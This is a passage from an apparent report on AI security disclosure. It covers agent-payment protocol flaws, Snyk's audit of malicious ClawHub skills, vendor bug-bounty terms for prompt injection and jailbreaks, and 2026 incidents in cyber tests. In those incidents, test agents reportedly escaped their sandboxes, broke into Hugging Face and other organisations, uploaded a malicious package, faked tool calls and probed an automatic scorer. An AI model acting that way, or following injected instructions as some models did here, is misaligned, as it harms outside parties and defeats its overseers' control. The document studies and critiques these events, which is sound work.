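The preprint also reveals more than the plan suggests. It names several of the faulty functions, which a skilled reader could look up in the public code. It even gives line numbers for one uAgents flaw, which can lock users out of their money but doesn't let an attacker take it.

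Withholding details of a flaw is harder when the finding comes with a test set, because a test that can trigger the flaw is close to a working attack. AIP-Bench's scenarios include the exact sequence of requests. Louck writes in one place that the dataset is already available and in another that the benchmark's files will follow after the embargo, so a developer reading the preprint couldn't tell how much an attacker already had.

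Google declined the AP2 reports under its bug bounty for open-source software, placing them in the "OT2/OT3" tier. Louck also lists three security advisories filed on GitHub separately from the bounty. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not responded by the time of the preprint. The preprint came out ten weeks before the deadline, so it can't show whether they fixed the flaws in time or whether Louck released the details as planned.

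Other companies may still copy the sample code into their products. According to Louck, three of the 14 flaws are only in Google's Python version. Eight are in both the Python and Go versions or in code they share. The other three come from the AP2 specification, so a company that follows the specification but writes all its own code could have them too.

Louck kept the AP2 details private even after Google refused to fix the issue, whereas Project Zero publishes the details in such cases. Keeping them private could protect companies that use AP2, but only if someone warned those companies in the meantime. The preprint gave a partial warning by listing all 14 flaws and recommending general repairs, which developers could start on without the attack code.

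Louck also published PCAT, a program that checks traffic between agents and payment services, so users could add some protection without waiting for the platforms. It blocked most of the attacks it was designed for and allowed all 10,000 harmless requests in the test. But 14 of the 33 flaws are in places PCAT can't reach, and some of its checks work only if services sign their responses. Louck tested it on attacks from the same study, so an attacker who adapts to it may succeed more often.

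Louck's list of recipients did not include the developers of the models, although the success of one attack depends on which model is used. CoralOS passes on service descriptions from a marketplace without verifying them, and an attacker can hide payment instructions in them. In 180 trials per model, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the payment to the attacker every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. CoralOS can verify where the descriptions come from, and OpenAI and Google could also use these results to make their models more resistant to the attack.

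### How Snyk counted flawed skills

OpenClaw is a personal-assistant agent, and ClawHub is its marketplace for add-ons called skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a task. It has the same permissions as the agent, so it may be able to read the user's files and passwords. According to Snyk (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub without a security review. New skills rose from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500 a day in early February.

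Snyk scanned 3,984 skills with a tool that combines fixed rules and AI models, and its staff checked hundreds by hand. It published the results on 5 February:

| Finding | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| At least one critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 76 | 1.9% |

Snyk detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills and found 1,467 skills with at least one flaw of any kind. In its misleading headline, Snyk instead reports prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. The most common flaw, found in 17.7% of skills, was reading outside content such as web pages, which exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection. Snyk acknowledges that reading such content is often the skill's whole purpose.

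The critical flaws are more serious, but Snyk's evidence for the scanner's accuracy is limited. The three tests for critical flaws each caught at least 91% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular skills from another registry, skills.sh. But Snyk based its tests on malicious skills it had already seen, so they might miss new methods of attack. Popular skills may also be more carefully written than most, so false alarms could be more common among less popular ones.

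Other audits agree much more closely on how many skills are malicious than on how many are flawed. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged 49 of them (also 1.9%) likely to be malicious. The two audits probably examined many of the same skills, so they are not fully independent. The security company ClawSecure found high or critical flaws in 30.6% of more than 2,890 skills, according to eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities*. The share of "flawed" skills depends heavily on what a scanner counts as a flaw, so it is a poor measure of whether a marketplace is getting safer.

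### Telling the publishers and the marketplace

When Snyk published the audit, it named eight malicious skills that were still on ClawHub, along with their authors, and called on the marketplace's maintainers and the community to act. Snyk does not mention telling the maintainers or any publisher privately first.

Going public about the malicious skills was reasonable because a private warning to the publisher would only have given the attacker time to hide, and users needed to know what to remove. Snyk could still have asked ClawHub to take down the eight skills a day earlier, so that nobody would install them after reading about them.

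Most publishers of flawed skills had probably made honest mistakes, and a private report would have been better for them. Snyk detected passwords, access keys or other secrets in 10.9% of the skills, or about 430. A publisher needs time to replace a leaked key before its location becomes public. Snyk says it put its complete dataset on GitHub, so if the dataset names these skills, it could help thieves find the keys.

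Writing to about 1,400 publishers would have taken a lot of work, but a marketplace could automate the notices. It could run the scan on each submitted skill, show the publisher the result and delay publication until someone has dealt with any critical finding.

Skills.sh began showing outside audits next to its skills. Within two weeks of Snyk's report, skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) displayed Snyk's result for claw-skill-guard, a skill that checks other skills for danger. Snyk rated it critical and warned that it reads skills from untrusted sources, which a checker has to do. In April, skills.sh's *cmd-latest-msg* (2026) showed a "Pass" from another auditor, Gen Agent Trust Hub, for a skill that reads a file without any protection against prompt injection. The auditor noted the weakness but still called the skill safe. Users can't interpret such labels well unless they know what each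 auditor counts as dangerous.

ClawHub also took some action. Rotifer, which develops a skill scanner, reported that two of the marketplace's ten most popular skills had disappeared from the listings and that a third of the top 50 carried a "Suspicious" label. ClawHub's measures therefore reached popular skills, but they may not have been a response to Snyk's report.

Scanning has limits even when a marketplace does it well. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) warns that attackers can keep changing a skill until it passes a scan. Snyk's scanner is free to download, so they can do this without submitting anything. Some skills also fetch instructions when they run, and the publisher can change those instructions after the skill passes inspection. Snyk found that 21% of the malicious skills fetched instructions this way.

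Removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't remove it from users' computers. Snyk advises people who installed a malicious skill to delete it, replace any passwords or keys it could have read, and check the agent's memory files for instructions the skill may have left there. The marketplace could check installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones and send this advice to affected users.

### Who should coordinate

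A finder can coordinate disclosure well when a flaw affects only a few vendors. Ingber and Ivgi, for example, knew which three companies had the problem and what each had got wrong. In such cases, a single form that reaches many recipients would save finders effort. But finders rarely know who has built products on those companies' code, and the project that publishes the code has better ways to reach those developers. AWS could announce the danger in Strands through its release notes and a security advisory, which developers' tools can pick up automatically.

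This fails when the upstream maintainers see nothing to announce. CERT/CC or another outside body could then assess the danger to people who build on the code and publish its own warning. Such a body would be even more useful for the AP2 flaws than for the Strands shortcut, because fixing the specification helps only if the companies that use it adopt the change, and someone has to bring them together to agree on a date. Louck could hardly do that alone for companies whose names are not public.

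ClawHub should coordinate reports about its skills, because it can remove them, block their publishers and look for copies. An outside auditor can name a malicious skill but can't stop the same person from uploading it again. Snyk linked more than 40 skills to a single account, all following the same pattern.

But the marketplace controls only its own copies. Snyk found four more malicious skills in a GitHub repository, ready to use but not yet on ClawHub, and only GitHub or the repository's owner could take those down. AWS's hosted harness can load skills directly from a customer's storage or code repository and doesn't inspect them, so removing a skill from ClawHub wouldn't affect those copies either. Agent developers could help by checking every skill, whatever its source, against a shared list of known malicious ones before the agent loads it.

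## Security tests that reached outside systems in 2026: who was told, and when

Usually a tester finds a flaw in someone else's product and tells the developer. In several cases in 2026, agents got onto the internet during security tests and attacked organisations that had no part in the tests. These were incidents, meaning events in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred. The tester had the agents' records and the attacked organisations often didn't know about the attacks, so the tester was responsible for telling them.

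All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Tester | Agents' activity | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 8–13 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, but one of the three organisations not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
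| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | Anthropic, August | By September; no exact date found | September |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | UK AISI, by 4 August | Authorities on the day of detection; no date found for the targets | 4 August |
| Meta | No date found | No date found | No date found | 5 or 6 August, after a press report |
| Google | May | No date found | No date found | September, after a press report |

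### Two investigations of one attack

The model-sharing site Hugging Face was the first to go public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face had detected the attack earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model had powered the agents. It advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected parties directly.

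OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation. On 20 July, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage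 account and the host name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

Each company had part of the evidence. If Hugging Face had already found the host name by 17 July, the companies might have identified the source three days earlier by sharing their evidence that day. OpenAI began the exchange that identified the source with a narrow request about credentials, before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, both companies might have kept investigating separately.

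### The signs OpenAI had earlier

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents created a repository on Hugging Face without permission, using access tokens that other people had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it wasn't allowed to.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages. They took it offline and preserved its storage. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

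Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI gives no indication that it knowingly withheld a notice.

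OpenAI was quicker to report the flaw in the package server. It told JFrog, the software's developer, on 6 July, the day after responders found the takeover. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a later JFrog release lists eight CVE identifiers credited to OpenAI. Reporting a vulnerability to a vendor is routine for a security team, unlike telling a website that your agents have been using its customers' passwords. The May activity shows that such a warning can be necessary even when nobody has broken into the website itself.

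In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the July attack had also involved four accounts on four other services, and that agents had accessed "a few" more accounts in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners but did not mention the people whose accounts the agents had used. Those people also need to know, because they have to replace any exposed passwords.

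### What each report on Hugging Face documents

Three detailed reports followed. Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a joint report the same day.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
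|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Platform logs, and the agents' logs from an outside sandbox they had used | Internal alerts, server records and files the agents left behind | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged |
| Period | 9–13 July | 20 April to late July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Most useful for | What the agents did to Hugging Face | When OpenAI received alerts and how it responded | How the agents worked together and why |

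Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models. A tester whose agents attack someone could offer this kind of help when it first contacts them.

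The outside investigators had much better access to information about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the scope. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at its offices, instead of the two initially planned, and spoke in depth with nine researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board.

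Even then, the records had gaps. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it, so METR can't rule out that agents changed the messages, though it thinks this unlikely. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their tool calls, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

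The investigators also had so much to read that they delegated much of it to AI agents, which made errors that took time to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of what it read.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that it made some editorial choices partly because it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed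 OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates accidents.

The investigation was still useful. OpenAI wrote in its 21 July announcement that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI's own account is the only source for when it received warnings and why it did not act on them. Hugging Face can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but cannot check OpenAI's internal alerts.

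### Incidents that Anthropic found in old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

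Anthropic sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its account on Thursday 30 July. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* points out that Anthropic went public before it had reached one of the three. Since Anthropic named none of them, this probably added little risk. Neither of the other two had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April, so at least one organisation had been affected for about three months before anyone told it.

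The count of three understates how many people one incident affected. A Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it, including one at the security company that Anthropic counts as the affected organisation. Anthropic also alerted PyPI. It later said it had notified all affected parties, but it's unclear whether this includes the owners of the other systems. When a tester can't identify everyone who installed a package, a public notice naming the package may be the only way to reach the rest.

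In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its July search had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, where it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

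Anthropic attributes both mistakes partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Still, waiting until September would have left three organisations unaware of a break-in for at least another month. They needed to know what the agent had accessed, and Anthropic could tell them that without knowing why the model acted as it did. It could have published the same facts in July and left open what the model believed.

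### What the institute, Meta and Google made public

The UK AI Security Institute publicly disclosed its incident on 4 August, a week after the activity ended. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. This happened 19 times in 122 test runs, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), and as far as the institute knows, none of the attempts succeeded or caused harm. Out-Law reports that the institute briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it detected the activity.

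The institute disclosed failed attacks, while OpenAI and Anthropic described the results of their wider searches by severity. OpenAI, for example, wrote in July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Readers therefore can't compare the organisations' incident counts, because a company that counted only successful break-ins would not have reported the institute's incidents.

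Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out about them. Mann reported for The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Fortune (2026) dates that story to Thursday 6 August, but a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cites a Reuters report of 5 August. In a statement included in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said an investigation was still under way.

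Google's case took longer to become public. Willison (2026) quotes a September report that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran, and that Google had confirmed it. Google and Meta may have told the affected companies long before these cases became public, and Meta may have needed time to investigate, but outsiders can't judge whether they were prompt without the dates.

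Irregular was in a better position than any of its customers to see that the cases were related. After Anthropic told it about the misconfiguration on 27 July, it could have checked its tests for other developers and warned them all. Irregular was investigating by the time Anthropic published, but it's unclear when it alerted Meta or Google.

### What a tester owes to outsiders

Before a test begins, the tester should name someone whose job is to warn outsiders if an agent reaches their systems. The tester can't predict every outside system an agent might reach, but it can arrange contacts in advance for the likely ones, such as the site that hosts the test's data, the public package registries, and any real company that shares a name with a fictional target, as happened in one of Anthropic's cases. If the tester uses an outside evaluator, their contract should specify which of them sends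 the warnings. The tester should also publish an address for questions about traffic from its test systems, so that a company that finds an unfamiliar host name in its logs knows whom to ask.

The tester also has to keep complete logs that timestamp each action, and store them where the agents can't alter them. Anthropic could find incidents from January and April because it had stored the transcripts. OpenAI could match its stolen credentials with Hugging Face's because it had preserved its files. But METR had doubts about the message board because OpenAI had copied it from a system that agents had controlled.

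Testers should notify affected parties as soon as they have evidence that an agent reached those parties' systems, even if the investigation has barely started. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials within about a day of the alert on 19 July, and Anthropic needed three days, including a weekend. A three-day limit therefore seems realistic, unless the law sets a shorter deadline. OpenAI now aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes when monitoring detects worrying behaviour. It also plans to decide who coordinates notices to affected parties, but its published plan sets no time limit for sending them.

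A public account should follow within days, with dated corrections as the tester learns more. It can leave out the victims' names. Publication helped uncover other cases in 2026, since Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. In her letter, Blunt Rochester asks for federal disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models, which would also cover companies that don't disclose voluntarily.

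METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR that goes further than OpenAI's did. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. These terms might let METR establish when Anthropic first had evidence of an attack.

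## What AI vendors accept as a report: a study of 264 vendors and the dispute over prompt injection

METR could negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic over what it would see and publish, but most people who find a flaw in an AI product have to accept the vendor's published terms. Those terms cover which flaws the vendor will consider, which ones it pays for, and when the finder may talk about them.

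Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting terms of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

### How the researchers compared the policies

Piao and colleagues took their vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. They chose nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms, and counted each company once. They then searched bug bounty platforms, the web, and the security.txt files in which website owners can say where to report flaws.

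They found no channel for 96 vendors, though about a quarter of these described their security practices on their websites. Of all 264 vendors, 40% paid for reports, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. Data science platforms were the least likely to have a channel, and model providers were among the most likely.

The researchers divided the AI-related text from 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce). They also recorded how often vendors declared each type of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

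| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection comes from only 14 statements and would fall to 57% if two of the ten accepting vendors changed their minds. The other 250 or so vendors took no position, so most people who hijack an agent can't tell from the vendor's policy whether it accepts reports of prompt injection.

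Vendors that excluded AI flaws gave reasons that would rule out many attacks on agents. Seven called the results expected behaviour, eight wanted more evidence of harm, five said the results weren't reproducible, and two said there was no direct fix. Money was less of a problem where vendors accepted AI flaws. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for them, 20 used their ordinary pay scale, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

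### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors explained how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, provided definitions, examples or separate severity scales. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, mostly just listed AI products or types of flaw in their usual policies. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate address without offering a reward.

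The 115 "silent" vendors had a reporting channel but did not address AI flaws in their policies. They may still accept such reports. Cursor, for example, has fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code, although its policy did not mention AI. Forty-nine of the 115 used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms have categories for AI flaws. A finder can pick the right category and still not know whether the vendor will consider the report.

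The label "restrictive" for the 103 vendors is misleading, because only seven of them refused AI reports. The other 96 had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. A start-up that hasn't published an email address may still welcome a report of a prompt injection. A refusal may also be temporary, as the bank Nubank said of its exclusion of applications built on language models.

The researchers studied policies up to August 2025 and could not measure how vendors treated actual reports. Their sample also leaves out companies that only add a chatbot to their website. Their preliminary analysis suggests that few of these companies have written terms for AI flaws, so the share of all agent operators with such terms is probably below 18%.

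### What the large vendors accept in 2026

OpenAI used to argue that model security issues were a poor fit for bug bounties because nobody could fix them directly. It changed its position for agents in March 2026, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harmful behaviour that might not qualify as a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), rewards go up to $20,000.

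To qualify, an injection must work at least 50% of the time. This gives OpenAI's staff something they can check and discourages people from submitting one lucky run out of hundreds. But it also excludes an injection that works one time in three, even though an attacker who sent it in ten emails would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts, which matters for attacks with a success rate near the 50% threshold. If an attack works exactly half the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, the reviewer will see fewer than five successes in about 38% of tests. OpenAI could keep the 50% rule for payment and still accept attacks that succeed less often as unpaid reports that state the number of attempts and successes.

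Anthropic's public bounty has no numerical threshold. The policy of 7 May 2026 covers only flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and does not mention prompt injection. A harness that skips a permission check should qualify as a code flaw, but it's unclear whether a report would qualify if every check works and the model follows an attacker's instructions.

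Two other rules in the policy are relevant to the repeated bypasses that Meged and RyotaK found in Anthropic's coding agents. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, so finders may still earn more by not pointing out the shared cause. Anthropic also said that it was working on a more complete fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix covered them. Meged had argued for a broader fix, but until Anthropic releases it, users remain exposed to bypasses that the company already knows about, so they need a warning even when the finder isn't paid.

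Google ran a separate programme for abuse of its AI products in the period that Piao and colleagues studied, but the programme excluded jailbreaks. Google reasoned that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks might be impossible. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that the exclusion was still in place in August 2026. They tried Google's feedback buttons but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement of their report.

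By August 2025, Microsoft had changed its AI terms more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to refine its rewards and grading. It published a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems, so finders could see how it would judge a report before they submitted it.

### Safe harbour for testing agents

Even a finder who has somewhere to send a report may worry about testing, because probing a model for harmful output can break the vendor's terms of use, and the vendor may close the finder's account or sue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, warned that AI companies discouraged independent safety research by implicitly threatening bans.

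CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced four years ago that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Companies can still sue or ban finders, so finders also need a safe harbour, which is a vendor's promise not to do so. In the Edinburgh study, 67% of policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

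In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise that its customers can adopt for AI testing. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, and exempt the research from some restrictions in its terms of use. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them over authorised work.

The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, which seriously limits its use for agents. Someone testing an email agent may be using one company's harness, another's model and a third's mail service, and needs permission from all three. OpenAI likewise tells participants in its safety bounty to follow third parties' terms when they test tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. Testers can lower the risk by creating both the attacker's and the victim's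 accounts themselves, but they still depend on services that haven't agreed to the tests.

Jailbreak testers have less assurance of legal protection. Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its bounty policy. It excludes jailbreaks from that bounty but invites people to report them by email, so a cautious tester can't be sure that the promise covers the testing behind such a report. Anthropic could resolve this by stating in one sentence whether it does.

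### Judging a flaw by its outcome

An attacker could steal the same customer records by typing database commands into a web form or by hiding instructions in an email to an agent, and either attack would harm the customers equally. On this view, both attacks exploit vulnerabilities, and the vendor should accept reports of either under its existing policy.

The scope counts support this approach. Vendors accepted 29 of the 32 AI flaws they described by the security goal violated, such as keeping one customer's data from another. A finder who can show that data was stolen doesn't have to argue about the type of attack, and the vendor doesn't have to rewrite its policy for each new technique.

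The outcome also helps to distinguish hijacking from jailbreaking. In a hijacking, an outsider turns the agent against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is often the attacker and the harm depends on what they do with the answer. OpenAI has good reason to exclude jailbreaks that only make a model rude. But a jailbreak that gives someone expert help with a weapon could have a far worse outcome than a stolen mailbox. Anyone who judges flaws by their outcomes should want a reporting channel for those jailbreaks too, even if it isn't the ordinary bug bounty.

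People can still disagree about which outcomes a product is supposed to prevent. When Mindgard found that Gemini CLI keeps trusting an approved folder after its files change, Google called this intended behaviour. Anthropic takes a similar position on a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. Other software may run the edited files, but Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and does not consider this a vulnerability.

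Anthropic has the better case of the two. A user who turns off confirmation for edits has chosen to let the agent make them, even if they haven't thought through the consequences. But a user who approves a folder has seen only what is in it that day, and may reasonably expect the agent to ask again if a stranger changes it. In both cases, the vendor should tell users plainly what the product won't protect them from. If the behaviour is intended, no fix is coming, so there is little reason to keep the finder from publishing.

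### Sharing prompt injections like malware

The security researcher Michael Bargury thinks private reporting is the wrong practice for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that blocking one malicious prompt does little for a vendor's users because someone will find another, often the same day, and that calling the flaw fixed makes people feel safer than they are.

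Bargury compares prompt injection to malware. Any general-purpose operating system can run harmful programs, so security teams share new malware quickly to help others recognise it, rather than reporting each example to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a patch. In his view, agents are similarly exposed because an attacker who takes control of one can make it do anything it could do for its user. Vendors choose how much power to give an agent, and users need vivid public examples to judge that choice.

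He would still report mistakes in an agent's architecture privately, because vendors can fix those. Guan's attack on the coding agents exploited this kind of mistake, since the lasting fix was to limit the agent's tools and credentials rather than block one command.

The comparison with malware is weaker when it comes to what people share. As Bargury notes, defenders often share a file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file without containing it. A hash of a prompt injection would be nearly useless, since an attacker could change a word and keep the effect. Defenders would learn more from the full text, but attackers could then copy it. Also, the malware that companies share has often already been used in attacks, while a researcher's new injection may be unknown to criminals.

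Sharing attacks privately may also do more good than Bargury suggests, because developers can train models on them, though Gray Swan's case doesn't show how much this helps. Some attacks are much more dangerous to publish than others. Posting one of the strongest from Gray Swan's competition would expose the customers of several companies at once.

Bargury's proposal works best for injections that criminals are already using and for simple ones that anyone could write. For a new attack that works on many products, the finder should first give the vendors a short, fixed period to respond. They may not be able to eliminate the weakness by then, but they can restrict an agent's tools or warn its users. When the period ends, the finder can describe the weakness publicly and decide separately whether the injection's full text would help defenders enough to justify publishing it.

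### When secrecy has no end date

The case for keeping findings confidential is strongest for jailbreaks that could help someone cause mass harm. Users of a vulnerable email agent can disconnect it once they hear about the flaw, but people threatened by a biological weapon can't protect themselves by learning that a chatbot would help build one. An attacker can copy a published jailbreak without much skill, and a slightly altered version may keep working after the vendor blocks the original.

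Anthropic follows this reasoning in its programme for biological jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that they took part, but they may not reveal what they found without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

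Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's biological programme has similar terms. They accept that finders shouldn't publish a working jailbreak before a fix, but object that these agreements never expire and may stop a finder from warning governments or other developers. Both look for jailbreaks themselves, so they know the problem first-hand and would benefit from looser terms.

Their objection about other developers is particularly strong. A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but someone who reports it to Anthropic under the NDA may not be free to tell OpenAI. Anthropic reserves the right to share the data, so it could pass on the warning, but the finder cannot make sure that it does. In its ordinary bounty policy, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting to other organisations.

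The company now runs programmes with very different terms:

| Anthropic programme | Who can report | What the finder may publish | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Nothing about the findings without consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | The findings, once the timing is agreed | None |
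| Flaws in infrastructure and code | Anyone | The findings, after written confirmation from Anthropic | Depends on the flaw |

The terms for cyber jailbreaks come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account. Anthropic announced its cyber jailbreak programme after the US government restricted access to Fable 5, reportedly because of a narrow cyber jailbreak. Anthropic says the restrictions ended on 30 June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

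The timing supports them but doesn't rule out a better reason for the difference. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in software, the developer can often repair it, but nobody can take back detailed instructions for a biological weapon once they are released. That would justify keeping the prompts, the model's answers and Anthropic's test questions secret indefinitely, but not hiding how many universal jailbreaks people found, how serious they were or how long Anthropic took to block them.

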